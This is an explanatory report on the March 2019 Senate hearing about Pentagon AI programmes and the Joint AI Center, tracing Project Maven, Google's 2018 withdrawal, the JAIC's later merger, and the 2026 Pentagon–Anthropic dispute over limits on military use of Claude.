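# The March 2019 Senate hearing on Pentagon AI initiatives and the Joint AI Center

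## What was the March 2019 hearing, and what led to it?

On 12 March 2019 a United States Senate subcommittee questioned three defence officials about the Pentagon's work on artificial intelligence (AI). Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan directed the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which the Pentagon had created the previous June to speed up and coordinate the military's use of AI. Peter Highnam was deputy director of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-term, high-risk military research. Michael Brown ran the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which tries out commercial technology in prototypes, usually within two years.

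The session ran from 2:37 to 3:53 p.m. and dealt mostly with management: who tracks the projects, how the Pentagon buys software, and where it will find staff. Google had already withdrawn from Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI project, but no senator mentioned this at the hearing.

### The subcommittee and its record

The Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Capabilities is part of the Senate Armed Services Committee, which drafts the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets American defence policy. According to the American Institute of Physics guide *Senate Armed Services Committee*, the subcommittee oversees the Pentagon's research and technology purchases, apart from nuclear weapons. It also oversees counterterrorism, special operations and intelligence, according to Breaking Defense's *Who's Who in Defense* (2025). Joni Ernst, a Republican from Iowa, chaired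 it in 2019 and again from 2025. In 2019, Gary Peters of Michigan had just become the ranking member, the senior senator of the minority party.

This was the subcommittee's first hearing of the 116th Congress, and four of its nine members attended: Ernst, Peters, Jeanne Shaheen of New Hampshire and Martin Heinrich of New Mexico. Ernst was the only Republican present. The Senate was voting at the time, so Ernst left after her first question and Peters presided until she returned. Shaheen arrived too late for the opening testimony.

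A hearing gathers information and decides nothing. The Congressional Research Service's *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026) sorts hearings into four kinds (legislative, oversight, investigative and confirmation) and notes that they often overlap. This one comes closest to oversight, since it concerned neither a bill nor an allegation of wrongdoing. The committee had no duty to write legislation afterwards, but senators could get officials' answers into the public record and consider them when drafting the next authorization act.

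The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives Within the Department of Defense* (2021), the record of the hearing, contains the spoken testimony, the witnesses' longer prepared statements, and written answers to 28 questions that senators submitted afterward. Heinrich sent twelve of those questions, Peters six and Ernst five. The other five came from Mazie Hirono of Hawaii, a subcommittee member who had not attended. In one written answer, Brown mentions a solicitation that his office released in April 2019, so the officials wrote at least some of the replies weeks after the hearing, when they had had time to consult colleagues.

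The Government Publishing Office took more than two and a half years to print the full hearing record. The Senate Armed Services Committee's PDF has a typesetting date of 4 November 2021. The spoken part is also available as a stenographic transcript, the committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on Artificial Intelligence Initiatives* (2019). The transcript is rougher to read because the editors of the printed version removed false starts and many uses of "so" and "and" at the start of sentences.

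### Three witnesses, three offices

Highnam had joined DARPA in February 2018. Before that he was research director at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and other imagery, and he had also run the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA. In his spoken testimony he divided the history of AI into waves. In the first, programmers wrote rules by hand, as in tax software. The second is machine learning, in which a system extracts patterns from large amounts of data. DARPA was now looking for a third, in which systems could reason in context and explain their conclusions. According to his prepared statement, DARPA had more than 24 programmes to advance AI itself and more than 55 others that made some use of it. It also had a campaign called AI Next, announced in September 2018 and worth over $2 billion across several years.

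Brown had been in his post for about six months. He had been chief executive of the security company Symantec and the storage company Quantum, and had then studied Chinese investment in American start-ups for the defence secretary. The DIU had offices in Silicon Valley, Boston, Austin and Washington. He told the senators that it aimed to sign a contract with a company within 60 days and to field a prototype within two years. According to his prepared statement, it had given contracts to 103 companies since June 2016, including 43 that were new to defence work.

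Shanahan's office, the JAIC, was the newest and by far the smallest relative to its task. He had led it for just over two months. He testified that it had 30 people, on loan from the armed services and other parts of the department, and he expected more than 50 within five months. Permanent posts would come only with the 2020 budget.

The three offices were meant to work in sequence. DARPA worked on technology that did not yet exist, the DIU tested what companies already sold, and the JAIC was to take whatever worked and spread it across the services. According to Shanahan's written answers, the Pentagon sought $927 million for its major AI programmes in fiscal year 2020, with $409 million for DARPA, $268 million for the JAIC and $250 million for Project Maven. The total for all military AI was classified.

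The Pentagon's own news story on the hearing, Cronk's *DOD’s Artificial Intelligence Initiatives Outlined Before Senate*, misidentifies DARPA's witness. It names the agency's director, Steven Walker, and attributes several of Highnam's quotations to him, including the remark that it was "a great time to be at DARPA". Both transcripts attribute these words to Highnam, and the committee's files hold his prepared statement under his own name, as Highnam (2019), in *Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*. The trade outlet MeriTalk, which covered the hearing the same day, also named Highnam as the witness.

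### From Project Maven to the JAIC

Shanahan owed his new job largely to his previous one. From April 2017 to December 2018, according to his official U.S. Air Force biography, *Lieutenant General John N.T. "Jack" Shanahan*, he directed the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, better known as Project Maven. The military was collecting far more drone video than its analysts could watch. According to Defense One's *Project Maven Overseer Will Lead Pentagon's New AI Center* (2018), Maven's software was meant to search the footage for objects of interest, such as a particular truck or person, and alert an analyst, who would decide what to do next. That could include a decision about targeting. In a written answer, Shanahan explained that by 2019 the project was expanding from video to high-altitude still images and captured enemy material.

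Defence officials called Maven a "pathfinder", meaning a model for later AI projects. It had bought from commercial companies, given users early versions of its software and then revised them, and the Pentagon wanted to do the same on a larger scale. Defense One quoted Paul Scharre, a specialist in autonomous weapons, as calling the JAIC "in many ways, an expansion of what Maven started". The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, had recommended such a center, though Defense One credits the idea to Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary.

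The Pentagon also had an administrative motive for creating the JAIC, because it had lost count of its AI projects. C4ISRNET's *Pentagon’s top artificial intelligence official to retire* later reported that leaders created the center after finding that nearly 600 projects and programmes involved AI in some way. At the hearing, Shanahan said that 511 projects had AI as their main focus, but conceded that the number depended on who was counting.

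Patrick Shanahan, then deputy secretary of defence, ordered the center's creation in a memo of 27 June 2018. The memo gave the work to Dana Deasy, the Pentagon's chief information officer, and called for a first set of projects within 90 days, according to C4ISRNET's *DoD stands up its artificial intelligence hub*. By March 2019 Patrick Shanahan was acting secretary of defence. He is a different man from General Shanahan, who was leading the center when he testified that "then-Deputy Secretary of Defense Shanahan" had ordered its creation.

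Deasy chose the general to run the center late that year, and several officials had confirmed the choice to C4ISRNET by 19 December (*How DoD is getting serious about artificial intelligence*, 2018). Under the memo, the JAIC was also to take over Maven, but this had happened only in part by the time of the hearing. The general's prepared statement listed Maven's work among the JAIC's early initiatives, while the 2020 budget request still funded the two separately.

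### The months before the hearing

Congress had been pressing the Pentagon on AI since the previous summer. Section 238 of the 2019 defence authorization act ordered the department to coordinate its AI work, and the same act created a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to advise the government. In December 2018 the House subcommittee of the same name held its own hearing, published as the House Armed Services Committee's *Department of Defense's Artificial Intelligence Structure, Investments, and Applications*. Inside Defense lists the witnesses as Deasy and Lisa Porter, a senior Pentagon research official. The Senate hearing covered the same subject, but with testimony from the people who ran the programmes instead of their superiors.

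On 11 February 2019 President Trump signed an executive order, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which called for more investment, common standards and training across the government. The next day the Pentagon released an unclassified summary of its first AI strategy, having already sent the full classified version to Congress. The strategy made the JAIC the focal point of the Pentagon's AI work.

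The new commission held its first meeting on 11 March, the day before the hearing. It had 15 members, and Inside Defense names the chairs as Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Work, the former deputy secretary. General Shanahan spoke to the commissioners and Senator Heinrich attended, but the meeting was closed to the public. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, complained in *US AI Commission Holds Secret Meeting on National AI Policy* (2019) that the commission had given no notice of the meeting and no chance to take part. The commission announced the meeting in a press release a day later, which EPIC (2020) reproduced among the exhibits in its case against the commission. At the hearing, Heinrich and Shanahan referred several times to what people had said at the meeting.

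Ernst gave her own reasons for the hearing in her opening remarks. A commission reviewing the National Defense Strategy had warned that the United States must stay ahead in five technologies (hypersonics, directed energy, AI, 5G and quantum computing), and she planned to spend the next few months on them, beginning with AI. She cited China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in the field "will rule the world". She dated the Chinese plan to the previous year, but it dates from July 2017, according to Brown's prepared statement. Her more practical worry was that the Pentagon now had to coordinate "hundreds of disparate AI efforts".

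### What the senators asked

Ernst therefore began by asking how DARPA, the JAIC and the services kept one another informed about research. Highnam said that his programme managers talked to likely users before a project began. Brown described quarterly and monthly meetings with senior officers and acquisition chiefs. Shanahan said that he could not yet tell whether all 511 projects served a common goal, and that his first task was to find out what they were and what they cost.

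Peters then discussed buying from companies, which he said were deterred by cumbersome procurement, late budgets and security reviews. Brown explained that the DIU published a short description of a problem and invited solutions, instead of issuing the usual detailed specifications. Asked whether he needed new legal powers, Shanahan said he had enough for the moment but might return in a year and "make a different case".

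Shaheen asked how the United States would keep China from taking the lead. Brown pointed to the Cold War, when the country relied on federal money for research, science education and a sense of national purpose. When she asked whether the country was doing those things now, he said only that it could always do more. She also raised the theft of intellectual property and argued that turning away foreign students worked against American interests.

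Heinrich announced a Senate caucus on AI, which was to start that week with Ernst and Peters among its members. He then asked whether the services were consulting the JAIC on AI projects that cost more than $15 million a year, as the Pentagon had told them to. "It's not fully in place yet," Shanahan replied. Shanahan thought Congress should judge the JAIC by what it delivered. He expected it to have capabilities to show in about a year, and thought it would take two years before anyone could begin to tell whether it was changing the department.

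In the second round of questions, Peters asked the panel for its biggest ethical concerns about military AI, then asked whether the agencies consulted philosophers and ethicists as well as engineers. Shanahan and Highnam answered, Brown did not speak, and the next senator changed the subject. Apart from a brief remark by Ernst that lethal autonomous weapons deserved fuller study, this was the senators' only spoken questioning about ethics.

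Shaheen then asked how small businesses could do more of the research. Highnam said that 36 per cent of DARPA's spending on AI research in fiscal year 2018 went to larger companies, 34 per cent to universities, 14 per cent to small businesses and the rest to government laboratories. Ernst closed with what she called the "more mundane" uses of AI, asking whether software could take over routine office work and help the Pentagon pass a financial audit. Shanahan thought that it could, and that savings might come sooner there than in the larger projects.

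*Chairman Ernst Holds ETC Subcommittee Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, a press release from Senator Joni Ernst's office the same day, says she also asked about recruiting and the use of reservists. Neither question is in the transcript. Her staff may have worked from a list of questions she didn't have time to ask.

Three of the 28 written questions were about ethics. Hirono asked who in the department was responsible for the ethical use of AI, and whether it treated ethical problems separately from technical errors. Heinrich asked Highnam and Shanahan how the Pentagon was addressing concerns about ethics and safety. Peters asked why Google had left Project Maven, and most of the other questions dealt with contracts, cloud computing, helicopter maintenance, recruitment and the poor state of the Pentagon's data.

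## What did the Pentagon promise from its AI strategy and new center, and what came of it?

At the time of the hearing, the Pentagon's AI strategy was about nine months old but had been public for only a month. Patrick Shanahan approved the classified version in June 2018, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon unveils strategy for military adoption of artificial intelligence* (2019), and ordered the JAIC's creation the same month. The unclassified summary listed five aims for the Department of Defense: use AI in important missions, spread it through shared data and tools, train and recruit specialists, work with companies, universities and allies, and lead in military ethics and AI safety.

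Many of the uses the department had in mind were ordinary, such as predicting when parts would fail, keeping the right spares in stock and automating repetitive office work. It also wanted software to help commanders interpret imagery. It expected the best ideas to come from people in the field, who would experiment for themselves. The JAIC's job was to provide what no single unit could easily build, such as shared data, reusable tools, common standards and cloud computing. The strategy called this the "common foundation". The JAIC also had to run its own projects, help set policy and attract skilled staff.

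### Research, prototypes and delivery

DARPA was investing in what Highnam called the third wave of AI. In his prepared statement to the Senate Armed Services Committee, he said that machine learning, the second wave, needed training data that cost too much and took too long to collect, label and check. He argued that the "real breakthrough" would come only when machines acquired common sense. The $2 billion AI Next campaign therefore paid both for making machine learning more reliable and for research into what might follow it.

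DARPA's Machine Common Sense programme began in October 2018 and took two approaches. Some researchers would build models that learned about objects, places and other agents as a small child does, and DARPA would compare their progress with the milestones of child development. Others would have software read the web to build a store of everyday knowledge, then test that knowledge against a benchmark of what an average adult knows.

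The next major advance came mostly from elsewhere. Companies built large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, by adding text and computing power on a huge scale. These models are second-wave systems in Highnam's terms, but they learn mostly from text that nobody has labelled by hand, so the need for labelled data proved a smaller obstacle than he thought. His worry about unexpected failures has held up better.

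DARPA was also trying to place research contracts faster. Under a program called AI Exploration, it posted a topic, gave applicants 30 days to respond and paid up to $1 million for about 18 months of work. Highnam said in written answers that the agency had made 48 awards worth $45 million in total, on average less than 90 days after announcing the topic.

The hand-over from DARPA to the JAIC, however, was still a plan. Highnam testified that he was glad to have a partner to take on the engineering, deployment and upkeep of AI software. Shanahan told Ernst that the two offices had only begun to discuss where DARPA's work would end and the JAIC's would start, and had not yet identified any programmes to transfer.

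The DIU had more results to report because it started with products that companies already sold. Brown's prepared statement describes xView, a 2018 competition to find software that could identify objects in overhead images. About 100 companies, universities and individuals submitted more than 4,000 entries, and he reported that the best were 300 per cent more accurate than the government's baseline. After Hurricane Florence, the winning software helped emergency workers find flooded areas and impassable roads. Another DIU project, VOLTRON, searched the software of weapons systems for security flaws and had already found previously unknown flaws in aircraft then in service.

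The JAIC divided its work into national mission initiatives, which it ran on problems shared by several services, and component mission initiatives, which one service or agency ran with the JAIC's help. The first two national initiatives dealt with disaster relief and predictive maintenance. Shanahan planned another on cyber defence for 2020 and was considering one on operations against rival powers. He said in written answers that he expected to spend about $30 million on six to ten component projects in 2020.

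### Predictive maintenance, from prototype to helicopter

Predictive maintenance was the clearest case of the DIU and the JAIC working in sequence. It uses past records and sensor readings to estimate when a part will fail, so that crews can replace it beforehand. Airlines already bought software for this, and the DIU hired one of their suppliers for a six-month prototype on the E-3 Sentry, an airborne radar plane.

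The supplier first compared the software's predictions for individual parts with what had happened to them. According to Brown's prepared statement, early results suggested that unscheduled repairs might fall by 28 per cent for six of the E-3's sub-systems and by over 32 per cent for ten on the C-5 transport plane. These were estimates, and nobody had yet measured a drop in breakdowns across a fleet. Brown nevertheless told the senators that such software could save the department billions of dollars, and he and Shanahan were arranging a production contract that any of the services could use.

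The JAIC chose a different aircraft for its own first attempt, the H-60 helicopter flown by the Army and its special operations forces. Shanahan's prepared statement said this was partly because there was enough data to train the software. But in his written answers to Hirono, he said that maintenance records often contained errors or lacked important details, and that the services recorded related systems inconsistently. The Navy had attributed some of its missing data to ships' limited communications.

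Both statements may be true, because data good enough to start on one helicopter might not be good enough to repeat the work across the services, which the strategy depended on. For the time being, the JAIC relied on specialists to correct the records and deal with the gaps. Shanahan wanted common data standards, partly so that future equipment purchases would give the government ownership of the data it needed. At the hearing, he called the helicopter project "seemingly simple" and suggested that its main value was what the department learned from it about managing data.

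### The JAIC's staff, money and powers

The JAIC had 30 borrowed staff to tackle these problems for the whole department. Its proposed 2020 budget of $268 million was about two-thirds of DARPA's. Nobody outside government could tell what share of all military AI spending this was, because the acting defence secretary had classified the total.

The center had more trouble finding people than money. In his written answer to Peters, Shanahan asked Congress for relief from the federal pay cap of $166,500 and for permission to offer retention bonuses to staff moving within the department. When he told Peters at the hearing that he had the authorities he needed, they were discussing how to buy technology.

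The JAIC's main influence over other offices came from the $15 million threshold that Heinrich had asked about. *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues, 2019), a review by the research organisation RAND, quotes the rule from the memo that created the center. The rule gave the JAIC little power in practice. According to Shanahan's prepared statement, the center would control neither the money for projects above the threshold nor the way the services ran them. It could encourage the services to share tools and lessons, manage data properly and test their systems rigorously. He expected it to have a greater role "over time, when properly resourced".

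He preferred to attract the services rather than police them. He told Ernst that he wanted to account for the department's 511 AI projects, "not to threaten somebody's budget", and told Heinrich that he would draw people in with funding, data and tools. This was sensible for a small new office, but a service that already had money and a project it liked had little reason to cooperate.

Heinrich asked whether Shanahan had the authority to coordinate the larger projects. Shanahan replied that section 238 "will grant those authorities", then added that he believed he already had them. Section 238 required the defence secretary to choose a senior official to coordinate the Pentagon's AI work. The deputy secretary did not give Shanahan that role until 2 October 2019, almost seven months after the hearing, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Audit of Governance and Protection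 of Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Data* (2020). JAIC officials told the auditors that, without the formal designation, they had lacked the authority to coordinate AI work across the department, contrary to what Shanahan had told Heinrich.

### What the reviewers found

Section 238 also called for a study of the Pentagon's AI work, which Shanahan had commissioned from RAND in December 2018. Tarraf and colleagues held 102 interviews with officials, companies and academics, studied six historical cases and published their review a year later. They concluded that the Pentagon had "failed to provide the JAIC with visibility, authorities, and resource commitments". The JAIC could list other offices' projects, but it could not direct their spending or stop a project that conflicted with the strategy. Tarraf and colleagues doubted that a list alone would do much to spread AI.

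They also found confusion about the JAIC's purpose. Some people wanted a library of good practice, others a specialist center for particular tasks, and others an agency that reported directly to the secretary or deputy secretary. The strategy contained no baselines or measures of success, so the JAIC had no agreed way to show progress.

The JAIC had paid for RAND's review and stood to benefit from the finding that it needed more power. But RAND also criticised the JAIC for lacking a five-year plan, and the inspector general's auditors, who did not work for the JAIC, found several of the same weaknesses. Their findings were not wholly independent of RAND's, because the auditors used its report as well as their own interviews.

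RAND gave the Pentagon two options. Congress could give the JAIC legal powers over AI budgets and staff in the services, or the Pentagon could strengthen the services' own AI offices under existing law. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon AI Efforts Disorganized* (2019) pointed out that giving the JAIC more power would require Congress to reverse course, since it had recently been handing authority over purchases back to the service chiefs.

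The inspector general's audit describes the JAIC in March 2020, a year after the hearing. Shanahan had told Heinrich that the center should have capabilities to show by about then. JAIC officials said they had concentrated on hiring permanent staff, developing the national initiatives and adopting ethical principles. The center had initially filled 27 posts with people on loan for up to six months, and its deputy director said the constant turnover would make it hard to do the job.

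Much of the coordination work was still undone. The JAIC was going to miss its March 2020 deadline for an AI governance system, meaning common rules, standards and priorities. It had taken no steps towards a central store of shared data and tools, although RAND had reported the previous year that work on other parts of the common foundation was under way. The department's chief information officer objected that the Department of Defense Inspector General had not given the JAIC full credit for its recent work, including a plan for a steering group and nine subcommittees.

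Even counting the projects was difficult. In April 2019, the auditors asked 23 parts of the department what AI projects they had and compared the replies with a list the Pentagon had begun compiling a year earlier, which included projects that had ended. It is unclear whether Shanahan's figure of 511 came from that list, but any count depended on what each office called AI. At the Air Force Research Laboratory, a technical manager classified one missile project as AI, while the project's own manager said it was not.

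Congress had ordered a standard definition of AI by August 2019. The chief information officer told the inspector general's auditors that a steering group had accepted the AI strategy's definition, but nobody had told the rest of the department. RAND thought a single definition would not help the Pentagon identify its AI investments, because the technology changed too quickly. The inspector general disagreed and had the better argument for the narrow purpose of counting projects, because Shanahan could not say what the department was spending on AI unless its offices agreed on what to include.

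It is harder to tell whether the JAIC passed Shanahan's one-year test. He wanted the national initiatives to make a difference and produce a return on investment, though he warned that this would take time to measure. By March 2020 the JAIC had projects under way, but without baselines it could not easily show what they had achieved.

His two-year test, whether the JAIC was beginning to change the department, was more ambitious than it sounds. In *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues (2021) estimated that if the Pentagon had started investing steadily in 2019, widespread use of AI would take up to five years in office and administrative systems, five to ten in most systems that support military missions, such as Maven, and more than ten for most AI in weapons. By that estimate, two years was long enough for early signs of change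 but not for AI to be in use across the department.

### New powers, then a merger

By the end of the second year, the JAIC was moving away from its own AI projects and towards finding and solving problems within the services, according to C4ISRNET's *Congress wants to boost the prominence of Pentagon's AI center* (2020). Shanahan had retired by then, but Congress was about to grant the center the kind of purchasing authority he had said he might come back to ask for.

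The 2021 defence authorization act made the JAIC's director report to the deputy secretary of defence instead of the chief information officer. It also created a board of outside advisers, according to Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021*. Another section, reproduced in AGORA's *Acquisition Authority of the Director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center*, required the defence secretary to give the director authority to buy technology. The compromise bill allowed up to $75 million a year in new contracts through fiscal year 2025, Inside Defense reported. President Trump vetoed the bill on 23 December 2020, but Congress overrode the veto, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Emerging Technologies Gain Support* (2021).

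These changes gave the JAIC more standing and let it sign its own contracts, though the $75 million limit was little more than a quarter of its 2020 budget request. Congress left the services in control of their own AI budgets.

Coordination was still a problem in 2022, when the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared the 2018 strategy with the elements it expects in a comprehensive one and surveyed officials about how well they worked together on AI. The resulting report, *Artificial Intelligence*, recommended that the Pentagon improve its strategies, its inventory of AI projects and its guidance on collaboration. Three years earlier, Shanahan had told Ernst that he would like to start by "getting our arms around all of the projects".

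That year, the Pentagon merged the JAIC with its chief data officer's staff, its Defense Digital Service and a data platform called Advana to form the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO). Putting data and AI under one official made sense after the trouble with maintenance records. But the JAIC had lasted only about four years, and RAND had expected the Pentagon to need a central office for ten or more years, until AI had spread widely enough that the Pentagon could do without one.

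The CDAO at first reported to the deputy secretary, as the JAIC had since the 2021 act. In August 2025 the Pentagon had it report to the under secretary for research and engineering instead. In his prepared statement, Shanahan had described long-term research as that official's job and near-term delivery as the JAIC's. The under secretary now oversaw both. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the department, issued a new AI strategy built around seven "pace-setting projects", each with one leader accountable for its results.

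## How did the witnesses explain Google's withdrawal from Project Maven?

The witnesses did not explain the withdrawal at the hearing. Google's name does not appear in the spoken testimony or the prepared statements in the Senate Armed Services Committee's record. Peters asked about the withdrawal afterwards in writing, and Shanahan replied that Google had acted for internal reasons and that it would be wrong for the Pentagon to speculate about them. Brown had already told the senators that, in general, Silicon Valley kept its distance from the Pentagon because the department was a poor customer. Neither man mentioned what Google's employees had said in public.

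### The protest of 2018

Google supplied image-recognition software for Maven under a subcontract. In April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to cancel the work and promise that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build technology for war. Managers had assured them that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons, but the employees replied that the military could easily use it to help with both once Google delivered it.

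In early June, Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. A week later it published AI principles that ruled out weapons, and surveillance that violated international norms, but allowed other military work such as cybersecurity and training. *Former General sees Pentagon painting 'bullseye' on Anthropic*, an Associated Press story (O'Brien, 2026), attributes both the decision and the pledge on weapons to the number of employees who protested.

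### Shanahan's written answer

Peters's question appears in the record under the heading "Google workforce objections to Maven". He asked why Google had pulled out, and what the Pentagon and the companies were doing to make sure the military could still work with Silicon Valley's best people.

Shanahan wrote that Google had been one of many subcontractors and had no direct contract with Maven or the JAIC. He said the company had finished the work it agreed to do and then publicly withdrew from consideration for any renewal. He attributed the decision to "entirely internal factors" and added that Google had given the government only limited information about them.

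This account described the contract accurately but was evasive about why Google withdrew. Shanahan had run Maven throughout the protest, and the employees' letter was public. It is also hard to see how he could be sure the reasons were entirely internal if Google had told the government so little. He may have been tactful, since the Pentagon still hoped to work with Google and similar companies.

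He was more open about the industry as a whole. He wrote that most AI companies did not depend on the Pentagon for much of their AI business, and that their employees "may have different motivations and ethical concerns" about national security work. This comes close to explaining Google's withdrawal, but he did not apply it to Google. His remedy was mainly persuasion. He wanted "two-way transparency" with companies and for the Pentagon to explain that AI could protect troops and reduce civilian casualties. He did not suggest any limit on how the military might use a company's software, although that use was what worried the employees.

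Shanahan ended his answer by saying that the Pentagon wanted companies that would support the "full range" of its missions, but that every company had a right to decide "whether and how" to work with it. He did not say what would happen if a company agreed to some missions and refused others.

Peters also asked Brown, in writing, whether there was a way to work with companies whose leaders or employees had concerns about military work. Brown recommended frequent, open communication and said that the DIU existed partly to rebuild such relationships.

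### Was the real obstacle money?

Brown testified that people often blamed cultural and ethical differences for the lack of cooperation, but "more often than not, the true deterrent is misaligned economics". He made the same claim in his prepared statement, citing an article that Rachel Olney had published in *War on the Rocks* that January.

The argument is strongest for start-ups. A young company may have only a few months of cash, and an ordinary Pentagon contract can take longer than that to arrive. The company may also have to accept unfamiliar demands over its intellectual property. Brown's office tried to remove these obstacles with commercial terms and quicker contracts.

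In his prepared statement, he supported the claim by citing the DIU's 103 contractors, many of them new to defence work. In a written answer to Heinrich, he added that more than 800 companies from 42 states and the District of Columbia had submitted proposals. That is about eight applicants for every contractor selected, so the DIU evidently had no trouble finding willing suppliers.

But these figures count only the companies that applied, so they cannot show why others stayed away. The type of work matters too, since an engineer might gladly work on aircraft maintenance, disaster relief or software security and still refuse to help analyse drone video. Those three were Brown's main examples when he told Peters at the hearing that the DIU tried to work almost exclusively on unclassified problems.

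Google in particular does not fit the theory, because it had plenty of cash and gave up work it already had. Economics may still have played a part, though not in the way Brown described. A company that earns little from the Pentagon, as Shanahan said most AI companies did, can afford to leave and may lose more by angering its engineers than by losing the contract.

Later events partly supported Brown. Google removed the pledge on weapons from its AI principles in February 2025. That summer the Pentagon awarded contracts of roughly $200 million each to Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, according to a discussion broadcast by WBUR (2026). Large AI companies were evidently willing to work for the military for that much money, and Google's objections had not been permanent.

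### A harsher tone two days later

On 14 March 2019 the full Senate Armed Services Committee questioned Patrick Shanahan, the acting defence secretary, and General Joseph Dunford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who sat on Ernst's subcommittee but had not attended its 12 March hearing, asked whether Google was refusing to work with the Pentagon while doing work in China that at least indirectly helped the Chinese government.

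Patrick Shanahan said that he had not heard the word "refuse", but that there was "a lack of willingness to support DOD programs". Dunford first said that Google's work in China was "indirectly benefitting the Chinese military", then that it was really "more of a direct benefit". *Chair of Joint Chiefs Declares Google Providing “Direct Benefit” to China’s Military* (2019), a press release from Senator Hawley's office, says in its introduction that both men confirmed a direct benefit. In the transcript it includes, only Dunford says so, and he gives no example. Google denied that it was working with the Chinese military.

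Brown's spoken testimony two days earlier may indicate what Dunford meant. Brown had told the subcommittee that, by law, China transferred every commercial AI innovation to its military immediately. If so, almost any AI research in China could help the Chinese armed forces, whatever the company intended. That would be a reason to worry about such research, but it does not show that the Chinese military had used anything from Google.

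General Shanahan's written answer was much milder than either man's testimony. He did not mention China, and he defended private companies' right to choose their contracts. His position was different from Dunford's, because the JAIC needed these companies' technology and could not force them to supply it.

### What Maven became

Maven later became a targeting system, which US forces used in the 2026 war with Iran. GZERO Media (2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had been part of the Maven Smart System, and on classified networks, since July 2025. With large language models, the military could process five times as many targets a day, though this figure doesn't measure how many of those targets were correct.

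The Google employees had argued that assurances about the software's first use would not bind the military later. By 2026, the project they had objected to was helping to select targets. Their own work on drone video was at most an early step toward this, because the project's language model came from another company and did not exist in 2018.

It is less clear that Maven's purpose had changed. Its official name had always included "algorithmic warfare", and analysts could already use its alerts in targeting. At the hearing, General Shanahan told Peters that Maven's algorithms were "light years away" from fully autonomous weapons. This was a fair description of software that found objects in video. But the employees who feared autonomous weapons had also objected to helping people carry out strikes, which his answer did not address.

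In 2026, the people closest to the project still considered its limits unsettled. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led Maven's early work, expected a review of where "the human" belonged in the process (Albergotti, 2026, *Pentagon AI architect on the future of warfare*). Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson published a book about Maven that year. The Carnegie Endowment, which interviewed her, called Maven America's most important military AI programme and complained that the government would not explain what such systems did.

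### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, unlike Google in 2018, wanted to keep working for the Pentagon. The department had used Claude in connection with military operations since 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). But Anthropic insisted that the Pentagon not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human operator.

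In January 2026 Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post summarising a later court opinion. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until that Friday to agree. Amodei refused the day before the deadline, saying the company could not "in good conscience accede".

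The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not decide how the military operates. Sean Parnell, its chief spokesman, said that unrestricted lawful use would keep Anthropic from "jeopardizing critical military operations". He also said that the military had no interest in either of the uses that Anthropic wanted to forbid, and that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal. Thayer (2026) defended the Pentagon for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that the military faces uncertainty in its operations when a company supplies something essential but keeps control over its lawful uses.

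Anthropic said it had asked only for narrow assurances. The Pentagon had offered a compromise, but in the company's view the wording would have let officials disregard the safeguards "at will". O'Brien reports that Amodei also noted that the Pentagon's two threats contradicted each other. It might declare Anthropic a security risk, or use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to gain wider use of Claude on the grounds that national security depended on it.

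If the Pentagon had no interest in the two forbidden uses, accepting the limits would have restricted it little in the short term. Its better argument was that the two sides might later disagree over whether a weapon was "fully autonomous", and it did not want to settle that with a supplier during an operation. Anthropic also had a reasonable answer to this, which was that a promise to obey the law offers less protection if the law changes or officials interpret it loosely.

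When Anthropic held out, the government went beyond cancelling a contract. President Trump and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label officials usually apply to foreign adversaries, and ordered every federal agency to permanently stop using its products. Defence contractors could no longer do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

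Employees at rival companies sided with Anthropic, much as Google's staff had protested in 2018. Workers at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting Amodei, and Fortune (2026) reports that more than 100 people at Google also sent a letter. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer at OpenAI, resigned in March over the same two issues, according to Ma (2026). Anthropic is the clearest exception to Brown's theory. It had overcome the economic obstacles and won a large contract, then risked that contract and its other customers over how the Pentagon could use its product. Manson, who wrote the Maven book, thought all sides were partly performing but the disagreement about limits was real.

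### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in California and in Washington because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and called them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", meaning that the government was punishing the company for its speech. She ruled for Anthropic on 27 August and wrote that the record the government had submitted to justify its actions "is slim". *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that her order blocked the wider campaign against the company, but still allowed the Pentagon to stop using Claude and choose another supplier.

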